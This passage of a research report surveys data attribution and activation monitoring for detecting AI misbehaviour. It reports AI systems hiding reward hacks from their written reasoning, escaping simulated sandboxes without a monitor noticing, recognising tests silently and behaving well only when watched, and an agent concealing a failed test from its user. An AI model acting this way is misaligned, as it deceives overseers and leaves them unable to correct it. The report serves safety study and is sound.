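| TrackStar | Uses compressed gradients and a rougher curvature at the final weights | No | 0.18 |

MAGIC is nearly exact, but it requires control of the training run. Methods that work from a finished model predict the effects of retraining only weakly, so their scores are better for finding groups of suspicious examples than for identifying a single example as the cause.

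Computing a gradient takes a forward and backward pass over the example, even if the gradient is then compressed. For a million fine-tuning examples of 500 tokens each, these passes take about 370 A100-hours on the example model at half the chip's peak speed. Running them over all the pretraining data takes as much compute as pretraining, so researchers usually score only a sample of it or only the fine-tuning data.

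### Insecure code and broader harm

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give malicious advice or act deceptively on subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A text filter is unlikely to predict it, because a code sample with a security hole contains no malicious advice.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, looked for the connection in gradients. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, runs each example forward through the whole model but backward through only the last four layers. For each weight matrix in those layers, it projects the gradient down to a 32 by 32 matrix and keeps the closest product of two 32-number vectors, u and v. This leaves 64 numbers. The similarity between a training example and a harmful answer, marked with a prime, is

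s = Σ (uᵀu′)(vᵀv′), summed over the chosen matrices.

SimpleLoRIF leaves out the curvature. Reddy and colleagues argue that they need only a ranking, but curvature can change a ranking, as the two-weight example showed. Experiments are therefore needed to justify leaving it out.

They collected harmful answers from two models fine-tuned on insecure code, then scored 6,000 insecure code samples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by similarity to those answers. The table shows the AUROC for ranking insecure samples above secure ones.

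| Model that supplied the gradients | Before insecure-code training | After | After, using the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |

The link is strong in Mistral and weak in Qwen, and it hardly exists in either model before the harmful training. SimpleLoRIF could therefore help explain this kind of misalignment afterwards, but these results don't suggest that it could give advance warning. The high figure also needs some caution because the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure samples and not on the secure ones, which could by itself make the two sets of gradients differ. Reddy and colleagues did not remove the high-scoring samples and retrain to test whether those samples caused the harm.

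### Filtering a million examples

The researchers did retrain in a second experiment. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can weaken a model's refusals even when no example looks harmful. The researchers scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, by their similarity to known unsafe answers, then removed the most similar 20 percent to create SafeTulu. The scoring took only about an hour on eight H100 GPUs, partly because the gradients came from a model with just 0.6 billion weights.

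GCG is an attack that appends an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request. The table shows how often it succeeded against models trained on each version of the data. The judge in the third column is a language model that removed the 20 percent of examples it rated least safe.

| Model trained | All data | Random 20% removed | Judge's 20% removed | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
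| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The headline figure of "up to 22%" is the relative reduction for Qwen, from 47.7 to 37.0 percent, which is about 11 percentage points. Success rates for a multi-turn attack fell less, by 3 to 7 points. Scores on tests of general ability mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data.

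The comparison with the judge slightly favours SafeTulu, because removing 20 percent of the data works best for gradient filtering but is too much for the judge. On the small Llama model, removing 10 percent with the judge lowered the success rate to 35.0 percent, still worse than SafeTulu's 30.3 percent. Removing 40 percent by gradient brought the rate back up to 39.0 percent, so filtering out more data doesn't always help.

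It is not clear what the removed examples have in common. The filter disproportionately removed maths examples with Python error messages, simple arithmetic stories and short coding tasks. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may teach a habit of immediate compliance, but stress that they haven't tested this. The filter also removed 39 percent of WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts and replies, including a plain refusal to help share illegal pornography. An example's similarity to unsafe answers may therefore partly reflect shared subject matter.

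### Which bad advice does the most damage

A harmfulness filter can do little to tell examples apart when every example in a dataset is harmful. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 45 percent of test questions, most of which had nothing to do with careers.

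To get a behaviour gradient, they sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and had another language model score them. They then subtracted each question's average score from the scores of its answers and weighted each answer's gradient by the result. Aligned and misaligned answers thus get weights of opposite sign, and whatever they share, such as being in English, largely cancels out.

Retraining without the most influential 20 percent of examples lowered the misalignment rate to about 40 percent. Removing the least influential 20 percent raised it to almost 55 percent, and removing a random 20 percent made almost no difference. Choosing examples with WildGuard, a text classifier for harmful content, had less effect. Removing those it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47 percent. Each condition had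 12 training runs, which makes these modest differences more credible.

Filtering helps only a little because even a small amount of bad advice causes a lot of misalignment. Training on a random 5 percent of the data produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. When half the dataset was good advice, filtering with WildGuard, a text classifier, could change the misalignment rate about as much as filtering with influence scores. A text filter is the simpler choice when the bad examples are easy to recognise.

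EK-FAC was only slightly better than plain gradient similarity in these tests, which supports omitting the curvature, as SimpleLoRIF does. Paulo and colleagues also found that the most influential examples differed between models. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and some were negative for careers and education. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually worked less well than filtering it with OLMo's own scores.

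SafeTulu seems to contradict this, since gradients from one small Qwen model also improved Llama and Olmo. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a general loss of safety leaves a similar trace in many models, while the link from narrow training data to unrelated harm depends on the model. An investigator tracing a specific incident should therefore use gradients from the model involved.

A language model rated the advice for qualities such as wrongness and overconfidence. Both ratings correlated moderately with influence, but choosing training data by them changed misalignment less than choosing by influence. So Paulo and colleagues can identify damaging examples but can't explain why they are damaging.

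### Using a concept as the target

An influence estimate for one harmful answer often identifies training text that shares the answer's incidental subjects. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) examined an answer about violent revenge that mentioned privacy and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced it to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

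Concept Influence replaces the behaviour measure φ with vᵀa, where a is an activation and v is a direction representing a concept, such as the coefficients of a probe for "evil". For the revenge answer, the leading topics became oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Across four datasets that mixed good and bad examples, filtering by Concept Influence changed the evil score of Qwen2.5-7B more than filtering by ordinary influence functions did.

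The method itself saves no time, but Kowal and colleagues show that two cheaper scores approximate it. The Vector Filter keeps only the dot product of the direction with the training example's own activation:

score(z) = vᵀa(z)

The first approximation is a probe score for a training example, and it needs no backward pass. The second, Projection Difference, subtracts the score of the model's own answer from the training answer's score, so it measures how far the training answer would move the model toward the concept.

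| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds |
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

The last two timings exclude the work of estimating the curvature. The scores that need little compute did well when the training data resembled the harm, as with bad medical advice. When the training data was faulty solutions to maths problems, the Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the examples that made the model more evil. Gradients were more reliable in such cases, where the training data does not resemble the harm.

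The Vector Filter, which takes little compute, performed best on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When trained on only the 5 percent that the Vector Filter ranked safest, the model also scored 67 for following instructions, but its evil score was 0.8. The evil scale runs from 0 to 100, so there was little harm to remove.

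### Do the top-ranked examples have the right property?

The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum, which is rare for large models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that several studies of language models found only a weak match between influence estimates and the effects of removing or reweighting data.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence estimates on pretraining data. They trained pairs of small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on the whole corpus, and the other on the corpus without any sentences that had a chosen property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("the boy hurt himself") or the two names in a fact. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For these questions, influence estimates should point to the removed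 sentences.

The influence methods' success varied by property. For sentences like "there are few cars", up to 86 percent of the ten top-ranked training sentences had the relevant property, compared with at most 30 percent for reflexives in the largest model and at most 35 percent for facts. A keyword search got 100 percent for reflexives but did worse than the best influence method for most other properties.

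Many of the apparent errors may be real influences. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could still help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19 percent mentioned both. Some of the sentences with one name may have influenced the model, because the team had also removed such sentences when the name was rare. Other errors occurred because scaling all gradients to the same length gave too much weight to fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

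In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on documents containing invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught the model each fact. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that EK-FAC recovered fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The share recovered by TRAK, another attribution method, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1.

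The evidence for a fact is usually in a few tokens, and averaging over the document dilutes it. The standard loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives a token, makes this worse. Its gradient is (1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds loss, −ln[p/(1 − p)]. If the model has learned to predict a token with 99 percent confidence, the standard gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient, even if that token states the fact.

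Yu and colleagues therefore used the log-odds loss and counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens, which raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. They also tested the log-odds loss on an outside benchmark of real facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining the model. Removing the documents TRAK ranked highest reduced the model's accuracy by 40 percent, compared with 8 percent before. The number of tokens to keep depends on the task, and an investigator with a real incident has no known answer to use for tuning it.

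Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models and found low agreement between rankings based on gradients, activations, text embeddings and shared words. A ranking from one method is therefore a weak basis for deciding what data to remove.

### When the model generates its own training data

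In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, called rollouts, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. An undesirable behaviour may therefore come from text the model wrote itself. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour with a known cause to test whether gradients can be used to find the responsible rollouts. He rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", but only on some rollouts early in training.

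In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded rollouts reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect. The rewarded rollouts were therefore a cause of the behaviour for an attribution method to find.

The gradient methods identified the affected training steps with more than four times the precision of guessing, but ranking steps by gradient size alone, with no information about the behaviour, did as well or better in two of three runs. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares rollouts within small groups, and the model learns nothing from a group whose rollouts all earn the same reward. The planted bonus made rewards differ, so the affected steps had larger gradients. The methods had found the steps where the model learned something, but they did not show which rollouts taught it the behaviour.

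Nautiyal then compared individual rollouts within each group. Rollouts with the planted word were also the ones the model was most likely to write, so he corrected for that likelihood. The table gives the AUROC for separating rollouts with the behaviour from those without it.

| Training run | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| Second | 0.624 | 0.524 |
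| Third | 0.629 | 0.737 |

Neither measure worked in every run. In the second run, a new set of rollouts from the same model lowered the figure for direction from 0.624 to 0.526. An audit based on a single run could therefore have reached either conclusion.

In all three runs, the gradient of the trigger tokens alone pointed partly in the same direction as a target built from the same word in real answers, with cosine similarities of 0.11 to 0.30. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that the evidence is concentrated in a few tokens, though Nautiyal tested only one planted word in a small model.

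*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) presents a more optimistic view, using influence scores during reinforcement learning to filter out rollouts with potentially spurious reasoning. Such a filter can be useful without identifying which training data caused a particular behaviour, so the two papers don't directly conflict.

### From a flagged incident to the training data

Estimating influence normally requires the model's weights and the training examples, and the more accurate methods also require checkpoints saved during training. Quirke and colleagues point out that outsiders can use MAGIC and SOURCE on open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen only for their own fine-tuning runs, because the developers released only the final weights. To study the original training, an outside evaluator would need the developer to supply the data and checkpoints.

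A developer that wants to investigate behaviour learned through reinforcement learning should also save the rollouts and their rewards. Nautiyal's logs stored only hashes of the rollouts, short codes that can't be turned back into text, so he had to generate new rollouts for his comparison.

Influence estimates suit an audit because they concern a behaviour that the model has already learned, and the remedy is to change the data and retrain. They would add little to a decision about whether to block one reply, but a live monitor can prompt the audit. Suppose the monitor flags an agent that hid a failed test from its user. The developer would first try to reproduce the behaviour on varied prompts and have a judge score the answers, since an estimate based on a single transcript tends to pick out training text with similar wording. The developer would then compute the behaviour gradient from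 the scored answers. If it has stored compressed gradients for its fine-tuning data, it can compare them with the new gradient without processing the data again.

The ranking then needs a test, such as retraining the model without the highest-ranked data. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on data that included hazardous biology, used MAGIC to find the 10 percent of tokens that contributed most to its biosecurity knowledge, and retrained without them. The loss on the biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed random tokens.

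Such tests can take far more compute than the ranking. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, validation by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours. A developer could use less compute by rerunning only the last stage of fine-tuning, or by retraining only a LoRA adapter, and could then repeat the run with several random seeds. If removing the top-ranked examples changes the behaviour no more than removing random ones, the developer still doesn't know which data caused it.

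## Whether internal signals add to what the text shows

An influence estimate starts from a behaviour that somebody has already noticed, often because a monitor flagged it. That monitor can work from text or from activations. One argument for using activations is that a probe takes less compute to run than a text monitor. A separate argument is that activations contain information the text lacks. A probe could save a lot of compute and still catch nothing that a careful reader of the transcript would miss. The Gemini probes, for example, used far less compute than prompted language models, but the larger prompted models made fewer errors overall.

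A model's weights and the exact tokens determine its activations, apart from small rounding differences, so activations can add only information about how that particular model processes the text. The text alone shows whether an answer explains how to build a bomb, but it may not show whether the model would have answered differently if the user had not stated an opinion. One model might give the same answer either way, while another might give it only to agree with the user.

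### Predicting what the model would otherwise have answered

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?*, tested monitors on a question of this second kind. They used posts in which people ask an online forum whether they were in the wrong. A model had to choose between two verdicts, and the user's message contained a hint in favour of one of them. Among the answers that followed the hint, the monitor had to pick out those the hint had changed. If q is the answer with the hint, q′ the answer without it and q* the hinted answer, the label is

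y = 1 if q = q* and q′ ≠ q*; y = 0 if q = q* and q′ = q*.

The design adapts a test from *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues. In a second task, an agent reviewed a proposed code change, and its tool returned a planted note claiming that a human had already approved it. The monitor had to predict whether the agent would have rejected the change without the note. Oldfield and colleagues ran the first task on four open models with 12 to 32 billion weights. They ran the second on only two, because the larger models accepted nearly every change or rejected nearly every one. They turned off written reasoning throughout, so no monitor could rely on it.

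Each monitor was a small LoRA adapter that was switched on only after the conversation had ended. The adapted model then answered a yes-or-no question appended to the conversation, such as "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" It could attend to the keys and values stored from the conversation at every layer, so nobody had to choose a layer in advance, as they would for a probe. The researchers also checked that such a monitor can use information that is absent from the text. They either added a random vector to one activation or subtracted it, and the monitor learned to report which they had done.

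They then trained separate monitors on altered versions of the same conversations. One version paraphrased the user's message. Another kept every word but packed the conversation into a single message with different formatting. A third kept the words and the format but added a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling the model that it was seeing a replay. Every monitor had to predict what the model had done in the original conversation. The table gives the AUROCs, averaged over five training runs.

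| Monitor | Hints, Qwen3-14B | Hints, Qwen3-32B | Hints, Gemma-4-12B | Hints, Gemma-4-31B | Planted note, Qwen3-14B | Planted note, Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked directly, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Reformatted | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
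| Added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Monitors trained on the original activations did best among the trained monitors on every model and task, but their AUROC was at most 0.014 higher than that of the best altered version. Paraphrasing lowered AUROC more, by 0.07 to 0.10 on the hint task. This larger drop is weak evidence of hidden information, because paraphrasing also removes the exact wording, which any text monitor would have.

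An advantage of 0.014 is small, but it matters more when scores are already near the maximum. On Qwen3-32B, it removes about a third of the remaining ranking errors. The advantage was also fairly consistent. In 21 of 24 comparisons between the original monitors and an alternative, the confidence interval was entirely above zero. The three exceptions all involved Gemma-4-12B.

Each altered version still uses activations from the same model on nearly the same words, so none of them is a text monitor. The experiment therefore shows that a monitor seldom needs the activations from the original run, but it does not measure how well an unrelated model would do with only the transcript. Oldfield and colleagues cite other recent experiments that made that comparison and found no consistent benefit from activations.

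The "original" activations also came from a replay, in which the software ran the recorded tokens through the model again. The resulting monitors performed almost identically to monitors trained during the live run. After an incident, a developer that has kept the weights and the exact tokens can therefore recover the information these monitors use, provided it replays the tokens in the same format.

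### Why the answer margin does so well

The answer margin is a baseline with no trained monitor at all:

margin = ln p(other answer) − ln p(hinted answer)

Both probabilities come from the run with the hint. A margin close to zero means the model gave the hinted answer only slightly more probability than the other answer, so it probably would have given the other answer without the hint.

Suppose the hint always adds 2 to the log-odds of the hinted answer. If the model gives that answer a probability of 95 percent, the log-odds are 2.94. Removing the hint would lower them to 0.94, or 72 percent, and the answer would stay the same. If the probability is 70 percent, removing the hint would lower the log-odds from 0.85 to −1.15, or 24 percent, and the answer would change. As long as the hint's effect is about the same size in every case, a threshold on the margin will almost perfectly separate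 the answers that would change without the hint from those that wouldn't.

The method fails when the size of the effect varies a lot, which may be what happened with the planted note. On Qwen3-14B, the margin's AUROC for the planted note was 0.56, little better than guessing, while the trained monitor's was 0.94. On Gemma-4-12B, the margin scored slightly higher than the trained monitor, but the difference could be due to chance. The margin is also hard to use on long agent tasks, which rarely come down to one choice between two tokens. However, it needs only log-probabilities, which are much easier for a developer to provide than activations.

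The margin was also weak on a subset of the forum posts. For about 13 to 17 percent of the test examples, rewording the post changed whether the hint had made a difference, because the model's answer without the hint depended on the phrasing. Every monitor did worse on these examples. The margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the rest, while the monitors trained on original activations had the highest average on all four models, often with a larger lead than on the full test set. Activations therefore seem most useful where the model's behaviour depends on details a reader would consider unimportant. A live monitor could not easily identify these cases, because it would have to run a paraphrase of each prompt.

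Original activations also helped when the monitor had to predict the effect of a hint the model had not yet seen. Oldfield and colleagues tested this only on Qwen3-14B and do not claim to know what in the activations produces the benefit.

### Harmful answers

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared probes with text monitors for detecting harmful content. They generated answers with Qwen2.5-32B, trained four kinds of probe on activations from layer 48, and tested them on answers not used in training. One text monitor was a model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same data as the probes. The other was Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier with 4 billion parameters, used without further training.

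The table gives results for complete answers first, then for monitors that scored each answer as the model wrote it. The researchers set the thresholds on separate calibration data, aiming for a false positive rate of 5 percent on complete answers.

| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful answers caught | Actual false positive rate | Caught during writing | Harmless answers that set off an alarm during writing | Median position of first alarm |
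|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 98.6% | 19.0% | 90.8% | 8.1% | 29.1% |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 95.4% | 10.4% | 61.8% | 14.5% | 25.7% |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.971 | 96.2% | 12.2% | 91.3% | 1.7% | 14.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 96.8% | 14.5% | 82.4% | 4.7% | 15.4% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 98.3% | 6.2% | 57.5% | 16.3% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 96.8% | 5.6% | 94.8% | 5.8% | 3.4% |

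The monitors have similar AUROCs but very different false positive rates. The mean probe appears to catch the most harmful answers, but it flagged 19 percent of harmless ones, almost four times the 5 percent target. On a service with a million harmless exchanges a day, that would mean 190,000 false alarms instead of the planned 50,000. The text monitors missed the target by about a percentage point. With a stricter target of 1 percent, the mean probe caught 89.6 percent of harmful answers at an actual false positive rate of 3.9 percent, while Qwen3Guard caught 95.1 percent at 2.1 percent. Qwen3Guard was therefore better on both measures, and the comparison does not depend on where the researchers set the thresholds.

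The monitors rank differently when they have to act before the answer is finished. The fine-tuned text monitor, which was nearly perfect on complete answers, caught only 57.5 percent of harmful answers while they were being written. Qwen3Guard caught the most and raised its alarms earliest. In a 500-token answer, its median first alarm would come after about 17 tokens, compared with about 72 for the rolling-window probe. But the rolling-window probe caught nearly as many harmful answers with less than a third of the false alarms. Guan and colleagues note that an early alarm does not necessarily come before the harmful part, because they measured the alarm's position only relative to the length of the answer.

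The rolling-window probe's computational advantage depends on using activations from the model as it writes the answer. When the probe had these activations, Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much additional computation as the probe. If the developer instead has to replay the transcript, running the 32-billion-weight model takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, while a 4-billion-weight text monitor takes about 8 × 10⁹. The probe then needs eight times as much computation as the text monitor and is less accurate.

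In their last experiment, Guan and colleagues used alarms from the rolling-window probe to block harmful answers in a replay. Smaller models had written the answers, and Qwen2.5-32B processed the finished text to supply the activations. In one case, harmless fine-tuning had weakened a safety-trained 14-billion-parameter model so much that jailbreaks succeeded half the time. Blocking cut their success rate to 4.2 percent and raised refusals of harmless prompts only from 10.8 to 12.4 percent. The attacks were not designed to evade the monitor, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

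The probe in that experiment used activations from a larger model, not from the model that wrote the answers. It therefore had no access to the writing model's internal state and was in effect a text monitor. Its success shows that activations are a convenient way to classify text. This supports the argument that probes save compute, but it does not test whether a model's activations reveal anything its text does not.

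A weak text monitor can also make activations look more informative than they are. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine tasks on which GPT-5.2, reading a model's written reasoning, performed poorly on unfamiliar data. The tasks included predicting a model's future actions and detecting the effect of an intervention. Probes often did better than GPT-5.2, but so did a simple classifier based on word frequencies. In those cases the evidence was in the text, and GPT-5.2 had failed to use it. A test of whether activations add information beyond the text therefore needs trained text classifiers among its baselines.

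### When the written reasoning omits something

The text of an exchange includes the model's actions, its answer and often its written reasoning, and these can disagree. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview was much more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to give outputs that were misleading compared with its own reasoning. A monitor with access to the reasoning could catch such cases without activations. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which covers 13 evaluations, found that monitors detected misbehaviour more easily when models wrote longer reasoning.

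That advantage depends on how developers train the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes its main figures.

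The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent at the end. Terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more frequent. If shortcuts also increased by 26 percent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned ones would have risen from 11 to about 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to about 80. In that case, a developer who counted only admissions in the reasoning would have seen a decrease even though the total number of shortcuts rose.

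In a comparable run where the reasoning was excluded from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the episode to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The solutions themselves contained signs of the shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention, and a text monitor that examines the code could look for those signs. The figures show that training can make written reasoning less useful, but they include no test of whether a probe would have caught the omitted shortcuts.

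Text monitoring may also become less reliable without any such accident. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening in pre-release tests, some faster than AISI's researchers had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the findings for a wider audience.

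One of these properties is that hard problems require visible working. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this could also plan several steps of an action without writing them down. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use.

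In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can access, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model refused in 64 percent of runs, which the 45 percent figure excludes, so at most about 16 percent of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

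These results show what a monitor can miss when it relies on actions or reasoning alone, which is a good reason to look for other signals. They don't show whether activations would reveal what such a monitor misses. The strongest evidence on that comes from attempts to measure whether a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Researchers call a model evaluation-aware if it distinguishes tests from real use. Such a model may behave well only in tests and so appear safer than it is. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking a model about testing suggests a test, so asking doesn't solve the problem. It also found that linear probes could extract the distinction between tests and real use from activations.

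According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Anthropic found unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview in 6.5 percent of cases and spoken awareness in 0.8 percent. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and the contrast supports its argument in the same article that outside evaluators should get more access.

Anthropic used probes and an activation verbalizer. The probes were built from contrasting prompts, such as ones that do and don't suggest a test. The verbalizer is a model that takes an activation as input and writes a description of it. Its descriptions can include things nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe can detect only the concept its builders chose.

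The percentages depend heavily on how and where the researchers measured, so none is a general rate for the model. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card, reports that the model privately considered a possible test in about 29 percent of behavioural-audit transcripts. Another summary, *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that spoken comments about being tested were about 30 percent more common than in Opus 4.6, but that Anthropic attributes this mainly to more refusals and to a change in how the model words them.

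Errors in the tools could also make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose a detector flags every transcript in which the model was aware, but also 3 percent of those in which it was not. If it flags 6.5 percent of all transcripts, the true share is only about 3.6 percent. If it instead misses half the real cases, the true share is about 7.4 percent. To correct the figure, researchers need to know both error rates, which they can measure only on transcripts where they already know whether the model was aware.

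### Checking a description of an activation

A person can check a monitor for harmful answers by reading the answers, but there is no text to check when a probe is meant to detect an unspoken thought. Prompts that suggest a test may also be more artificial or extreme than ordinary ones, so a probe meant to detect awareness of a test may detect artificiality instead, much as a harm probe can learn the topic. Even a probe that correctly detects signs of a test shows only that the model has registered them, not that they affect what it does.

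Written descriptions of activations are also weak evidence because a language model can write a plausible sentence about almost any input. Oldfield and colleagues note that such descriptions are hard to evaluate and sometimes contain invented details. They also cite an experiment on factual recall in which methods given only the text did just as well as methods that described activations. If a prompt is obviously a test, a verbalizer might guess this from the subject of the conversation, which the activation also reflects.

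A natural language autoencoder uses one network to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from those words, which provides a partial check on the description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have preserved much of the information. The description still might not mean what a human reader takes it to mean, and a false detail could survive if it has little effect on the reconstruction. Apollo Research reports that in one Anthropic analysis, these descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness 16 percent of the time, although the model never mentioned it.

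Experiments that change the activations provide stronger evidence. Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card includes a section on inhibiting the internal representations of evaluation awareness. Apollo Research reports that doing this in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview somewhat increased certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. This suggests that the representations affect behaviour, though weakening a direction can also disturb other things the model computes along it. Random directions of the same strength are a useful control because they show how much any disturbance would change behaviour.

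Apollo Research and OpenAI ran a similar experiment on written reasoning. They edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and measured how often it then took covert actions. Removing comments about being tested raised the rate from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and inserting such comments lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent, so stating that it was being tested affected o3's behaviour. The experiment didn't require access to activations, but it did require the ability to edit the model's reasoning, which an ordinary API does not offer.

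Researchers can also create known answers by training a model to add something harmless, such as type hints, to its code whenever it believes it is in a test. If the model does this but its reasoning doesn't mention a test, researchers have independent evidence of unspoken awareness, and they can measure how often a probe or a description agrees with it. However, a planted belief may be easier to detect than one the model developed in ordinary training.

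### Which risks the evidence covers

The case for relying on text is strongest for detecting harmful requests and answers. Judges label these by reading the text, so a good enough monitor needs nothing else, and in Guan and colleagues' tests a text monitor was more accurate than a probe. For this task, the evidence for using activations is that it takes less compute, which holds only if the monitor runs inside the model that serves the user.

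For hints and prompt injections, the text shows the attempted influence but not whether it changed the answer. Oldfield and colleagues found a small advantage for original activations on this kind of risk. However, their models chose between two answers without written reasoning, a very different setting from an agent that works for hours and leaves a long record.

Evidence that a model recognises a test without saying so bears on another risk, that good behaviour in the test may not continue in real use. Later Claude models show the same pattern. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes rates of evaluation awareness as significant and says that the model does not always express it. Anthropic's analysis of activations also suggested that the model recognised some reckless or destructive actions as transgressions while carrying them out. A text monitor could have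 flagged these actions, but the activations help the developer judge whether they were mistakes, which affects how it should respond.

Better evidence would be most useful for silent shortcuts and unseen planning. The Gemini and AISI results show that written reasoning can leave these out, but not how much a probe would recover. Researchers could test this directly by planting a known form of misbehaviour in a model, training the model not to mention it, and running a probe and a strong text monitor on the same transcripts, with every action visible to the monitor. The text monitor should get as many labelled examples as the probe, since otherwise the probe might do better only because it had more training data.

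## How developers use internal signals in live monitoring

A developer that serves its own model can run a probe on every token and run a text classifier, which takes far more compute, only on the exchanges the probe flags. It can compute gradient attribution and influence estimates later, when someone investigates an incident and replays the stored transcript.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

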